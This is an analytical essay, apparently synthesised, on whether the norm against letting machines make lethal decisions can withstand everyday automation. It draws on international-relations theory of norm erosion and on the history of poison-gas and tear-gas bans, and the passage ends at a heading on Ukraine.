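# Can norms against delegating lethal decisions to AI survive the spread of automation in civilian life?

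## Background: the norm and the argument that everyday automation weakens it

The norm against delegating lethal decisions to machines is the view that a human, not a computer, should decide whether to kill a person. Many governments, humanitarian organisations and members of the public hold it in some form. It applies most directly to autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once a person activates them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing paper for US legislators, about 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations have called for a ban on such weapons before they spread.

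Civilian life, meanwhile, has become more automated. Computers steer some cars, trade shares faster than any person could follow, and help with a growing amount of office work. People disagree about whether the norm against letting machines decide to kill can last in such a society, largely because they disagree about what sustains it. Familiarity may weaken the norm if it rests on a general unease about machines making decisions, but chatbots and driverless cars may have no bearing on it if it rests on a particular moral objection to killing by machine. Armies may also abandon it for their own reasons, whatever civilians think.

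### From suggestion to full delegation

Delegation comes in degrees. Take an attack on a vehicle that an army believes to be carrying enemy troops. The army could arrange it in at least four ways:

- Software suggests the target. A program sifts drone video and other sensor data and marks the vehicle as a likely enemy transport. An officer accepts or rejects the suggestion, and a crew then fires an ordinary weapon. Software of this kind is a decision-support system.
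- A person approves each attack. A drone finds and follows the vehicle on its own but fires only on its operator's command. Military writers call this having a human "in the loop". A missile that steers itself towards a vehicle its operator has picked out belongs here too.
- A person supervises. The drone picks out the vehicle and starts the attack by itself, while an operator watches and can call it off. The human is "on the loop".
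- No person takes part after launch. The drone circles over a stretch of country and strikes whatever matches a stored description of a military vehicle. The human is "out of the loop".

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, defines autonomous weapons in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). The definition covers both supervised and unsupervised drones, because neither needs a person's approval to strike. The drone's sensors compare its surroundings with a "target profile", such as the shape, heat signature or speed of a type of military vehicle, and a match triggers the attack. The definition doesn't require artificial intelligence, so it also covers landmines. The ICRC also points out that a person always decides to launch the weapon, but doesn't choose which vehicle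 it hits, or exactly when and where.

The norm most clearly forbids a weapon that hunts people when nobody is in a position to stop it. Other cases are disputed, partly because people disagree about which targets are acceptable. *Autonomy in weapons systems*, a chapter of an online course on arms control, treats automatic defence against incoming munitions as acceptable within limits of time and place, since the targets are lifeless. It reports a deeper objection to weapons aimed at people, based on human dignity. According to this argument, soldiers have dignity just as civilians do, and a machine violates it by reducing them to data points, because it is not a moral agent. The objection applies however accurately the machine distinguishes soldiers from bystanders.

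Vehicles are harder to classify as targets than missiles or people. The ICRC would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly or whose effects the user cannot adequately predict, and would restrict the rest by type of target, duration, area and human supervision. A tank is a military object by its nature, but a farm truck becomes one only while soldiers are using it, and a weapon's stored target profile is poorly suited to detecting that change. A supervised weapon might therefore be allowed to attack the tank, far from civilians, but not the truck. Yet the tank has a crew, who would die as surely as infantry would, without anyone having chosen them in particular.

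Another disagreement is over whether software that doesn't fire anything can count as an autonomous weapon. The ICRC leaves decision-support systems out of its paper. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue in *Defining Autonomy* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CSIS, that a program should count if it can select targets and direct weapons against them without an operator. If such a program assigns a target vehicle to the nearest drone, and the drone only carries out the order, the choice to strike happens in the program. Bondar and Mande want the US military to adopt this definition and also to move faster on autonomy.

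Human involvement also varies in quality. An officer with ten seconds to accept or reject a marked vehicle is formally in the loop. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, set a higher standard, under which the person must be able to understand what the system is doing, monitor it, step in when it goes wrong and answer for the outcome. Human control in this sense means being able to understand, direct and stop a use of force. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence website, takes nearly the opposite view. It argues that talk of "loops" implies a continuous watch which even conventional weapons lack, and that the judgement that matters is the one a person makes before deploying the weapon. On that view, the unsupervised drone could satisfy the norm if its commander had judged well at launch.

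Official language does little to settle this. The US Department of Defense requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a 2018 US government paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service calls "appropriate" a flexible term. British doctrine uses the phrase "context-appropriate human involvement", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. People even use "autonomous weapons" in competing senses, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026). Two governments can therefore both profess the norm while drawing the line at different points in the list above.

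### A norm with little specific law behind it

A norm is a shared standard of what a given kind of actor ought to do. It can exist without a law, and it can survive breaches. For example, people still queue even though some jump the queue every day. A taboo is a norm so strong that people treat breaking it as abhorrent and hardly consider doing so.

Norm erosion means that people stop treating a norm as binding. How the violator and others react to a violation is better evidence of erosion than the violation itself. An army that sends an unsupervised drone to attack people and then denies it, or claims it was an emergency, still shows the norm some respect. If the army announces the attack as routine and nobody protests, the norm has lost its force.

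By these definitions, the restraint on autonomous killing is a norm but hardly a taboo. US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, and the Congressional Research Service notes that senior defence officials have said the country may be compelled to develop them if its competitors do, which suggests that they do not regard the option as unthinkable. The norm is also young, so it could fail either by weakening or by never becoming firmly established.

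A descriptive norm is a belief about what people commonly do ("everyone here pushes in"), while an injunctive norm is a belief about what people ought to do ("you should wait your turn"). Jungherr and colleagues draw a different distinction, between a norm that develops in international politics and the convictions of individuals. Diplomats may keep affirming a principle that the public has stopped caring about, or drop one that the public still holds.

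No treaty specifically bans autonomous weapons, but the general law of war applies to them, as the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) reaffirmed in 2019. The CCW, a treaty with 128 parties, decides by consensus and hosts the UN talks on these weapons. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the talks will continue until 2028 after Russia blocked formal negotiations.

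The most important duties in existing law require attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians and civilian objects, to refrain from attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the military gain, and to take precautions. The ICRC argues that the commander of the drone over the road must therefore judge in advance every strike it might make, against whatever might trigger it, for as long as it stays active. A bus could pull in beside the vehicle an hour after launch. The ICRC concludes that commanders can meet these duties only under tight limits on target, place and time, and that meeting them is hard or impossible when such weapons are used against people.

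Others read the same law more permissively. The legal scholars Anderson and Waxman (2013) hold in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* that a machine's selection of a target breaks no rule in itself, though the weapon must be capable of accurate aim and each use must pass the ordinary legal tests. The ICRC acknowledged in a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General that states differ over what existing law requires. Because the law is so open to interpretation, much of the restraint has to come from the norm.

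### The argument in four steps

The worry about everyday automation is a chain of four claims:

1. Living with automated decisions makes people accept them in civilian matters.
2. What is common comes to seem right, so that a descriptive norm turns into an injunctive one.
3. That acceptance carries over to killing.
4. Weaker public disapproval frees states to act.

Anderson and Waxman predicted early on that, as driverless cars and robotic surgery prove safer than human drivers and surgeons, "our basic notions about machine and human decision-making will evolve". They thought a public that accepts self-driving cars would probably expect the same technology in weapons, and might even find it immoral to withhold it. They were arguing against a ban, and saw this change as closer to learning from experience than to the decay others fear.

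Their version of the argument depends on reasons, while the claim that what is common comes to seem right depends on habit. Someone who trusts driverless cars because of their accident record has grounds for trusting an autonomous weapon only if it also has a good record, say in sparing civilians, but someone who has merely stopped noticing that machines decide things needs no such record. Habit is more troubling for the norm because evidence about weapons would do little to counter it.

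Usage figures show that AI is familiar, but not that people accept its decisions. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026). Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% use it daily. Most of this use involves no life-or-death decision. Much of it is barely delegation, because someone who asks a chatbot to draft a letter still reads the draft and decides whether to send it.

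The most contestable step in the argument is that acceptance of everyday automation carries over to killing. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that it may, because few people know anything about military systems and so may judge them by the AI they meet every day. Their survey of nine countries partly supports this. But they also say that people may start from the principle that no machine should take a life, or from their general attitude to military force. In either case, a good experience with a chatbot would change little. Killing someone is also a failure for a driverless car but the intended result for a weapon, so a person can consistently welcome the car and reject the weapon.

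Even a real change in public opinion would matter only if public opinion had been restraining governments. It may restrain them through campaigns and elections, and the law gives it a small role too. The Martens Clause, a provision of the Geneva Conventions, keeps people under the protection of "the dictates of public conscience" in cases that treaties do not cover. If the public stopped objecting to autonomous weapons, arguments against them based on that clause would be much weaker. Governments that develop weapons in secret, or that believe they are losing a war, may pay little attention to public opinion or the clause.

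### Erosion from inside warfare, and the opposite possibility

The rival explanation is that military need and small changes in practice weaken the norm regardless of civilian attitudes, and would do so even if civilians never used AI.

The radio link between a drone and its operator shows the need most clearly. Bondar and Mande, writing for CSIS, describe this link as the critical weakness of present drones because jamming, terrain or distance can cut it, and most drones then fall or drift off course. Suppose the drone following the vehicle loses its link in the last kilometre. Engineers add software that keeps it on the vehicle its operator chose. The vehicle disappears behind trees, so they add software that finds it again. Later the drone loses the vehicle completely, so they add software that lets it pick another of the same type. The operator no longer chooses the target, although nobody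 proposed handing that decision to a machine.

Anderson and Waxman foresaw a similar progression on the ground. At first, a robot scout would alert a soldier, who would decide whether to fire. In a later version, the soldier could only veto an attack the robot had begun. Later still, the robot would fire without asking permission unless it estimated civilian harm above a set level. Competition adds pressure to automate, because an enemy's fast automated weapons create a demand for equally fast defences.

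Armed forces have reasons to resist giving up autonomy in weapons. *Stepping back from the brink* (Sauer 2021) attributes the difficulty of regulation partly to autonomy's military value. *Autonomy in weapons systems* makes a comparison with earlier bans: blinding lasers were a niche weapon that states could give up with little military loss, whereas many militaries expect autonomy to change war as much as the engine did when it replaced the horse. In September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The ICRC sees the danger largely in military practice, and warns that a widening range of targets and settings, swarms, and AI in targeting could erode the existing limits.

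Civilian habit and the demands of warfare could both be at work, and civilian industry supplies some of the same technology to both, so a rise in autonomous weapons alongside a rise in civilian AI would reveal little about the cause. When and where changes begin would be better evidence. If civilian habit is the cause, disapproval should weaken first among people who live with a lot of automation, including those in countries at peace, and policy should loosen afterwards. If the cause is warfare, the changes should begin in armies that face jamming or a capable enemy, and public opinion may shift later or not at all.

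Civilian experience might also strengthen the norm. People who have watched a machine refuse a deserving claim or misread a road may become less willing to trust one with a weapon. Those who are used to having a human review an automated refusal of credit may expect at least as much when a life is at stake. The worry that everyday automation weakens the norm assumes that good experiences of civilian AI affect how people view AI weapons, and if they do, bad experiences should too.

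In June 2018 the ICRC (2019) brought together independent experts in autonomy, AI and robotics to draw lessons about human control from civilian autonomous systems. It concluded that civilian experience can inform efforts to keep human control over weapons meaningful and effective. That lesson is for engineers and the people who write rules, but a meeting of experts could not test whether the wider public draws any such lesson from its own dealings with machines.

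## Theory: what makes international norms last or fail

Public disapproval is only one of the things that can sustain a norm between states. Scholars of international relations have also studied pressure from other governments, the wording of the rule, the power of those who want to end it, and the routines of the armies and ministries that apply it. They disagree about which of these matters most, and often about whether a given norm still holds. Some judge a norm's strength by its legal standing, others by how well states comply with it or how widely they endorse it. Lesch and Zimmermann (2025), in *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations*, report that such differences have often led to competing conclusions. The norm against letting machines decide to kill looks weak if judged by law and stronger if judged by endorsement. Outsiders can't easily tell how well armies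 comply with it.

### How a norm takes hold

Most later work builds on *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998), which describes three stages in the life of a norm. In the first, emergence, committed people called norm entrepreneurs persuade governments to adopt a new standard. Henry Dunant, a Geneva banker, did this after his experience at the battle of Solferino in 1859, campaigning for armies to spare the wounded and those who treat them. Once enough states have joined, a cascade begins, in which governments adopt the norm even without pressure at home because they want to look legitimate, fit in with their peers or think well of themselves. In the last stage, internalisation, people stop arguing about the norm. For example, hardly anyone now debates whether medics deserve protection in war.

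Votes for women spread this way. Campaigners took from 1848 to 1930 to win over the first twenty states, all of which had strong domestic movements. About 48 more followed in the next twenty years, some without such pressure. Finnemore and Sikkink conclude from cases like this that a cascade rarely starts before a third of all states have adopted a norm. Which states adopt it also matters, because a ban on a weapon achieves little if the countries that make and use it don't join.

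A ban on autonomous weapons is not close to that threshold. *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* (Bode and Huelss, 2018) reports that 22 states wanted a ban in November 2017, none of them a major developer of the technology. About 30 states want one now, but a third of the world's states would be more than 60. Many more governments want new rules of some kind, and most say that people should keep control over the use of force, so a norm worded more loosely than a ban may already have passed the threshold.

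Finnemore and Sikkink argue that domestic influences matter most while a norm is emerging, and much less once international institutions have adopted it. If they are right, a public that grew used to machine decisions in everyday life over the next few years could do more damage to the norm against delegating lethal decisions to AI than it could once that norm was settled. The campaign for the norm would only have to stall, as the temperance movement did. Many of the people who worked for women's suffrage also organised that movement, but it never won over a critical mass of states.

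### How a norm fails

The three stages explain the rise of norms better than their decline. Panke and Petersohn's *Why Some Norms Disappear?* (2012) traces decline to unpunished breaches. They consider a norm gone once people no longer describe the new behaviour as a breach. Their *Norm challenges and norm death* (2016) uses six cases to work out when a challenge kills a norm and when it only narrows it. Challengers are more likely to succeed when they are stronger than the norm's defenders. The result then depends on how precise the norm is and how stable its surroundings are. A precise norm in changing surroundings dies because nobody can reinterpret it to fit, while a vague norm in stable surroundings survives with a smaller scope.

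Some of the states that want autonomy in weapons are very powerful, and both technology and warfare are changing fast, so a norm's survival depends heavily on its wording. "A person must approve every attack" is precise, but it is already hard to apply to a drone that loses its radio link in the last kilometre. The American formula, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is vague. A vague norm in changing surroundings fits neither of Panke and Petersohn's clear cases. It seems more likely to be reinterpreted than abandoned, since a government gains little by renouncing words that hardly bind it. Campaigners are usually advised to seek clear and specific norms, and Finnemore and Sikkink cite research in which these prove more effective than ambiguous ones, but the same clarity may leave a norm unable to adapt later.

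Disputes about a norm do not always weaken it. In *Things We Lost in the Fire*, Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013) distinguish disputes over how a norm applies from disputes over whether it is valid. Drafters cannot foresee every situation, so disputes about application are normal, and settling them can make the rule more precise. In a dispute about validity, opponents challenge the obligation itself. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann use the responsibility to protect, the principle that states should protect populations from mass atrocities, as an example of a dispute about application. They use the ban on commercial whaling to illustrate a dispute about validity, since its opponents began by arguing about how it applied and ended by questioning whether it should exist.

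Most disagreements between governments over autonomous weapons are about how the norm applies, such as whether supervision counts as control or whether a commander's judgement at launch is enough. Anderson and Waxman's suggestion that people may one day think it immoral to withhold autonomy from weapons concerns the norm's validity, because the duty would then be to grant autonomy rather than withhold it.

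Deitelhoff and Zimmermann expect more disputes about how to apply a norm when it is abstract and when it demands action instead of restraint. A duty to "keep human control" has both features. They also think such disputes do harm when they never end, because people can then no longer tell what the norm requires or recognise a violation. *International Norm Disputes* (2023), which compares six cases ranging from the slave trade to the International Criminal Court, supports this. The norms stayed robust under disputes about application so long as the disputes did not become permanent. States have discussed autonomous weapons in the CCW since 2014 without settling what human control means.

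Open rejection may harm a norm less than all this implies. Governments that reject a norm usually explain why. *Indeterminacy, Uncertain Contexts and the Dual Nature of Norms*, an essay on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, points out that these explanations confirm that the norm exists and can help to fix its meaning. A state that silently disregarded the norm would do neither.

Percy and Sandholtz (2022), in *Why norms rarely die*, doubt that "death" describes what happens to most norms. They re-examined four norms that other scholars had called dead or dying, including those against torture and unrestricted submarine warfare, and concluded that none had simply disappeared. Norms instead become obsolete, are replaced or change in scope. They argue that compliance is a poor test of a norm's strength because norms can recover from long periods of violation. They attribute this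 resilience to the larger structures of rules that individual norms belong to.

Percy and Sandholtz count a norm as dead only when it no longer exists in any form, and few norms would ever meet so strict a definition. If states one day agreed that a machine may choose its human targets as long as it errs no more often than a soldier, that could count as a modification of the norm, but it would give up the principle people now defend, that a person should make the choice. The support of other rules is also less reassuring for a norm this young. If the norm failed, the general law of war would remain, but on Anderson and Waxman's reading that law does not require a person to choose the target.

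*How Norms Die*, by Fazal and Gunitsky, treats norms as more fragile and describes a slow and a quick way they can collapse. In the slow one, states commit minor breaches at the edges of a norm, which weakens if its supporters tolerate them. The paper's example is Russia's annexation of Crimea, which took part of a country, whereas Iraq had tried to take all of Kuwait. In the quick one, powerful states change their minds, as Britain did about the slave trade. But the slave trade was a long-accepted practice that became forbidden, so it offers little guidance on how a prohibition collapses. The slow process is closer to how engineers might automate a drone through successive software updates.

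### Standards set by practice

Bode and Huelss contend that norms can change without anyone arguing, protesting or knowingly breaking a rule. They distinguish fundamental norms, which concern what is morally right and which people debate in public, from procedural norms, which concern what works in a particular organisation. An army's procedural norms include efficiency, obedience to orders, survival and defeating the enemy. Procedural norms grow out of practice, meaning the repeated ways people develop, test, train with and use a weapon.

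The process might begin when an army adopts a system because it is faster than a human crew or keeps soldiers out of danger. Operators would settle into a routine, which would become the accepted way of doing the job. When somebody later asked what "meaningful human control" requires, people would point to the routine because competent professionals already follow it. The public principle would keep its wording, but existing practice would determine what it means. Diplomats who then tried to write a rule would find a standard already in place and armies organised around it.

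Bode and Huelss draw their evidence from the American use of remotely piloted drones. Strikes became routine while their legality was still disputed, and defenders cited their precision and the safety of American troops. In a 2013 poll, 75% of American voters approved of drone strikes on people and other targets that threatened the United States. The poll does not show whether the practice produced the approval, and those drones had human pilots. Bode and Huelss offer the outline of a research programme, with an example that makes it plausible.

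In Finnemore and Sikkink's life cycle, activists and diplomats argue for a standard and states then follow it. Bode and Huelss argue that behaviour can come first and the standard can grow out of it, without anyone having proposed it. A quiet period may therefore mean that everyone takes the norm for granted, or that practice has emptied the norm of content and nobody has noticed. Finnemore and Sikkink also allow that habit and new procedures can shift norms gradually and by accident, but they discuss habit mainly as something that consolidates a norm after a cascade.

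If a norm is simply what people do, it cannot explain why they do it. Bernstein, Glas and Laurence avoid this problem in *Norms, Practices, and Social Change in Global Politics* by treating norms and practices as separate things that can each change without the other. Sometimes people challenge a norm deliberately. At other times they learn new skills that open a gap between norm and practice, or drift into new behaviour without intending to. The people involved may not notice the change. Bernstein and colleagues write that most outside observers see marked changes in UN peacekeeping over the decades, while peacekeepers themselves often report continuity. An officer who used to pick targets and now approves suggestions from software may likewise feel that he decides as he always did.

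The worry about everyday automation is also that people may come to see a practice as right because it is common. Bode and Huelss describe much the same process among soldiers and engineers, and it can happen without civilians taking part. If they are right, the norm against delegating lethal decisions to AI could weaken even in a country whose public had never used a chatbot.

### What earlier campaigns had to work with

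Campaigners against autonomous weapons took much of their method from the campaigns that led to bans on blinding lasers in 1995 and anti-personnel landmines in 1997, though the method suits autonomous weapons less well. They built a coalition, supplied governments with expertise and asked for a treaty against a type of weapon. Like the landmine campaigners, they argued prominently that the weapon could not tell civilians from soldiers.

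Landmines and blinding lasers are recognisable objects, whereas autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon and that operators may be able to switch on and off. Campaigners against those weapons could also describe a particular injury, the loss of limbs or sight, but the victim of an autonomous drone dies in an ordinary explosion. The phrase "killer robots" attracts attention but makes the subject sound like science fiction, which helps those who call a ban premature. The argument that machines cannot recognise civilians will no longer hold if engineers make them good at it.

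Finnemore and Sikkink cite Keck and Sikkink's finding that norms spread most readily when they protect vulnerable people from bodily harm and a short causal chain connects the act with the injury. With an autonomous weapon, the chain runs through programmers, commanders and sensors. Finnemore and Sikkink also cite Richard Price, who argues that chemical weapons are no more terrible than other weapons that states never prohibited in the same way. If he is right, horror at a weapon depends partly on how campaigners and governments portray it, and a norm against autonomous weapons could survive even though a drone strike looks ordinary.

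A campaign could adapt by leading with the human dignity objection, which better sensors would not resolve. It could also call for a duty to keep human control, so that negotiators would not have to define a category of weapon. By Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's reasoning, though, such a duty would lead to more disputes than a prohibition would.

The choice of forum raises a similar problem. The landmine campaign left the CCW and won its treaty in talks led by Canada that allowed a two-thirds vote. By 2020 no influential government had taken the lead on autonomous weapons. The CCW could in theory vote by majority too, because it decides by consensus out of tradition and is not required to. But *International Norm Disputes* found that in its modern cases challengers began to dispute a norm's validity when they saw the institutions behind it as unfair. A treaty adopted over the objections of the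 main military powers might provoke the same reaction.

Campaigners also want states to act before the weapon is in wide use, but it is unclear whether this helps. Nobody can foresee how a technology will develop, so an early rule may cover too much or too little. A weapon that has not yet had victims provokes little outrage, and states that expect it to be useful are reluctant to give it up untried. But armies can renounce a weapon more easily before they have built their plans around it, and later negotiators can extend even a flawed rule.

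Bullets are an example of such an extension. In 1868 nineteen states renounced explosive bullets in the St Petersburg Declaration. In the 1890s Britain began to make expanding "dum-dum" bullets, which the declaration did not cover because they did not explode. Critics said they violated its spirit. Delegates at The Hague banned them in 1899, partly because they resembled explosive bullets, and Britain had accepted the ban by 1907. The delegates also agreed in 1899 to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons, but states failed to renew it effectively, and all the major belligerents of the First World War bombed enemy cities.

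Britain's position on bombing from the air also shows that a government can support banning a weapon because it expects the weapon to be useful. Britain refused the 1899 restriction but supported extending it in 1907, because by then it feared that aircraft would threaten its naval supremacy. A government that expects to fall behind in military AI has a similar reason to want limits on autonomous weapons, whether or not it thinks they violate human dignity.

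### Five conditions for reading the historical cases

None of these theories amounts to a formula, but together they suggest what to look for in the history of other weapons and methods of war:

- The norm draws a clear line. People on both sides know what it forbids, so they can recognise a violation, though a very precise rule may break when technology changes.
- Others can see breaches. Disapproval requires a known act and a known culprit.
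- The weapon's effects cause revulsion. A distinctive injury helps, and so do campaigners who can connect the weapon with something people already abhor.
- The weapon has limited military value. The value that governments expect matters more than its real value, which they often misjudge.
- Institutions respond to breaches. Someone has the job of naming violations and making them costly, so that small ones do not accumulate.

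The norm against delegating lethal decisions to machines is currently weak on all five. Governments disagree about what it prohibits, many armies expect a great deal from autonomy, and a single objection can stop the CCW from acting. People do feel revulsion, but more at how the machine chooses its victims than at what happens to them.

The five conditions do not include civilian familiarity with a technology because these theories give it no separate role. The historical cases can therefore help test the worry that familiarity through everyday automation wears norms down on its own. If it does, bans should have failed more often where civilians lived with the underlying technology, even when the five conditions favoured the ban. Otherwise, the five conditions alone should account for the outcomes.

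### Breaches that look like compliance

Unlike most rules of war, which govern what an army does to people, the norm on lethal decisions governs who decides, and an observer of the attack usually cannot see that. Suppose a drone destroys a truck. The army kept to the norm if a distant operator chose the truck, but broke it, in its strict form, if software did. The burnt-out truck looks the same in both cases, and the wreckage of the drone may too, since the difference can lie in a software setting. Survivors of torture can testify to what their captors did, but survivors of this strike do not know who or what selected them. Bode and Huelss could not even establish how easily South Korea's border sentry robot might switch to firing on its own.

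Even people inside the army may not know whether an officer exercised any judgement when he approved a suggestion from software. If he had only ten seconds, he can still truthfully report that a human made the decision. The records will match his report, but they won't show what he was thinking.

All this makes the norm hard to enforce through disapproval, because governments cannot shame a state for a breach they cannot establish, and an army can easily deny the charge. It also makes erosion hard to detect, because observers cannot judge a norm's strength from the reaction to a breach that nobody knows about. Practice can shift a long way in the meantime. For that reason, Bode and Huelss's account suits this norm better than a ban on landmines, which leave physical evidence.

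A hidden breach at least sets no public example. But when armies cannot detect each other's breaches, they also cannot tell whether the other side is showing restraint. A commander who assumes that the enemy's drones already choose their own targets has a reason to let his own do the same, even if the assumption is false.

Some breaches leave evidence. If drones keep finding new targets after jamming has cut every radio link, no operator can be choosing those targets, and one person cannot pick targets for several hundred drones that strike within a minute. Manufacturers advertise autonomy to buyers, while budgets, manuals and training courses give some idea of how armies mean to use it. These materials are better evidence of what a force has bought and practised than of who chose a particular target, so they can support criticism of a policy but will seldom prove a breach.

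## History: weapon bans whose technology is ordinary in civilian life

Treaties forbid a military use of chlorine, which waterworks use to disinfect drinking water, of tear gas, which police use to disperse crowds, and of lasers, which supermarket tills use to read barcodes. If familiarity with a technology were enough to weaken restraint in war, these bans should have been among the least effective.

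Some civilian uses resemble the forbidden ones much more than others do. Police use tear gas to hurt people until they leave, which is roughly what an army would use it for, whereas a waterworks doesn't direct chlorine at anyone. Tear gas and expanding bullets, which police forces fire at people, therefore test the worry about everyday automation better than chlorine does.

### Poison gas, from an early promise to a full ban

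At the Hague conference of 1899, before anyone had a useful gas shell, states promised not to use projectiles whose sole object was to spread "asphyxiating or deleterious gases". The American naval delegate, Alfred Mahan, opposed the declaration, and the United States did not sign. He objected that no such shell yet existed, and that suffocating soldiers was no crueller than drowning hundreds of sailors by sinking their ship at night.

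The promise failed in the first major war that tested it. In August 1914 French soldiers took tear-gas cartridges to the front, similar to munitions the Paris police had used against armed criminals, and Germany soon fired irritant shells. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened thousands of cylinders and let the wind carry chlorine over the Allied trenches. German officials argued that the promise covered only projectiles, not cylinders. Britain released chlorine that September, and the main armies on the Western Front later fired phosgene and mustard gas. By common estimates, gas caused more than a million casualties in the war, including about 90,000 deaths.

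Civilian chemistry contributed to gas warfare mainly by supplying the chemicals. Germany's dye industry already made chlorine in bulk, so the army could try a new weapon without building new factories. Allied newspapers treated the chlorine attack as an atrocity even though the chemical was already familiar.

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas in war by any means of delivery. States could still make and store gas, and many reserved the right to use it against an enemy that used it first, so for them the Protocol banned only first use. Italy had ratified the Protocol but sprayed mustard gas on Ethiopians from aircraft in 1935 and 1936. Japan, which had not ratified it, used gas in China. The armies that fought in Europe in the Second World War held large stocks of gas and left them almost entirely unused in battle. This restraint applied only to combat. Nazi Germany murdered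 millions of people with gas in its camps, many of them with a commercial pesticide.

After Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran in the 1980s, and killed thousands of Kurdish civilians at Halabja in 1988, governments agreed on a stronger ban, the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. It prohibits making, holding and transferring chemical weapons as well as using them. It also set up the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has 193 member states and inspects their chemical plants. By 2023 its inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared. Lena Trabucco writes in an essay for the Hoover Institution that monitoring institutions and near-universal condemnation reinforce the resulting taboo.

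The Chemical Weapons Convention could not outlaw all dangerous chemicals, because industry needs them, so it defines a weapon by its purpose. Phosgene, for example, killed more soldiers than any other gas in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. Under the treaty, a toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or law enforcement, and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose. A waterworks can therefore keep a tank of chlorine that would be illegal if it were meant for bombs.

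### Stigma or fear of retaliation

The political scientist Richard Price traces the stigma against poison gas more to historical accidents than to what gas does to people. Shells and machine guns killed far more people than gas did in the First World War, and armies have come to accept other weapons that once horrified people. In 1139, for example, a church council forbade using the crossbow against Christians as "hateful to God", but the ban had little effect.

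In Price's account, the declaration of 1899 failed but still mattered, because it had made gas a separate category of weapon and anyone who used it had to justify it. After the war the American chemical industry, which wanted protection from foreign competitors, joined the army's gas service in advertising gas as the weapon of the future. Their publicity helped convince people that gas could wipe out cities, which strengthened the case for a ban. Governments also came to treat abstaining from gas as a mark of civilisation, which made it easier to excuse gas attacks on peoples they considered uncivilised.

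A simpler explanation is that gas gave little advantage to an army whose enemy could retaliate with it. Masks reduced its effect, the wind could blow it back, and contaminated ground slowed the attacker's own advance. *Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026) cites a 1949 account by Hermann Ochsner, who wrote that Hitler decided against large-scale gas warfare mainly because he feared Allied gas attacks on Germany. The use of gas against the Ethiopians, the Chinese and the Kurds of Halabja supports this explanation, because none of them could retaliate with gas.

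Fear of retaliation explains less well why the United States never used gas in the Pacific war. By 1945 Japan had little means of retaliating against American cities, and American troops were suffering heavy losses against soldiers in caves and bunkers, where gas is especially effective. Some American commanders proposed using it. President Roosevelt had declared in 1943 that civilised opinion had outlawed such weapons and that his country would not use them first. Price and Nina Tannenwald argued in 1996 that self-interest alone could not explain such restraint. Stigma and low military value probably reinforced each other, because officers who doubted they would ever be allowed to use gas had little reason to prepare for it.

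Neither explanation depends on how accustomed people were to chemicals. Cities began to chlorinate their water early in the twentieth century, and hostility to gas warfare grew over the same decades. This is evidence against the simplest version of the worry about everyday automation, that familiarity with a technology is enough to weaken norms against using it to kill. The evidence is weak, because swimming in chlorinated water doesn't accustom people to gas warfare. Much everyday AI is similarly remote from killing.

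### Why police may use a gas that armies may not

Tear gas is an informal name for several irritants that the Convention calls riot control agents. They quickly cause pain or disability that disappears soon after exposure ends. The Convention permits them for "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes" and forbids them "as a method of warfare".

To many people, it seems backwards to ban in war a gas that police may use on rioters. Samuel Longuet's *Permitted for law enforcement purposes but prohibited in the conduct of hostilities* (2016) collects examples of American officials who said so. In March 1965 Dean Rusk and Robert McNamara, the secretaries of state and defence, defended the use of tear gas in Vietnam by saying that police forces everywhere used it against riots. In February 2003, shortly before the invasion of Iraq, the defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld complained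 that American troops could often shoot a person dead but could not use a non-lethal gas on him. Britain, America's main ally, took a stricter view. That same month a minister told parliament that the prohibition applied "in any armed conflict" (Hansard, 2003).

The first of Longuet's two arguments for the distinction concerns dose. The effect of a gas depends on its concentration in the air multiplied by the time a person breathes it. For CS, a common tear gas, he gives an incapacitating dose of at most 10 milligrams per cubic metre for one minute, and a lethal dose of at least 25,000. The lethal dose is at least 2,500 times the incapacitating one, whereas for the nerve agent sarin it is only twice the incapacitating dose. A protester in an open street can walk away long before the gas becomes dangerous. Soldiers in a dugout breathe it in a confined space and may be shot if they leave, so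 they inhale a much larger share of the lethal dose.

The second argument is that using tear gas can lead to escalation. Troops who see a cloud drifting towards them can't easily tell whether it is tear gas or something deadlier, and may retaliate with a deadlier gas. Banning every gas gives both sides a rule they can recognise, even though it also prohibits some uses that would have done little harm.

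Rusk and McNamara inferred that a practice was acceptable in war because it was common at home. The worry about everyday automation is that people will reason the same way about delegating lethal decisions to AI. Rusk and McNamara's argument did not prevail. Australia, Portugal and the United Kingdom also questioned around 1970 whether the Geneva Protocol covered tear gas, but most states held that it did. In 1993, when police had already been using tear gas routinely for decades, governments wrote the prohibition explicitly into the Chemical Weapons Convention.

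Critics have also used the military ban to discredit the civilian practice. During the 2014 protests in Ferguson, Missouri, they asked why police were firing tear gas at citizens when soldiers could not fire it at enemies. So people may notice the contrast between the two rules without concluding that the stricter one should be relaxed.

### Tear gas in Ukraine

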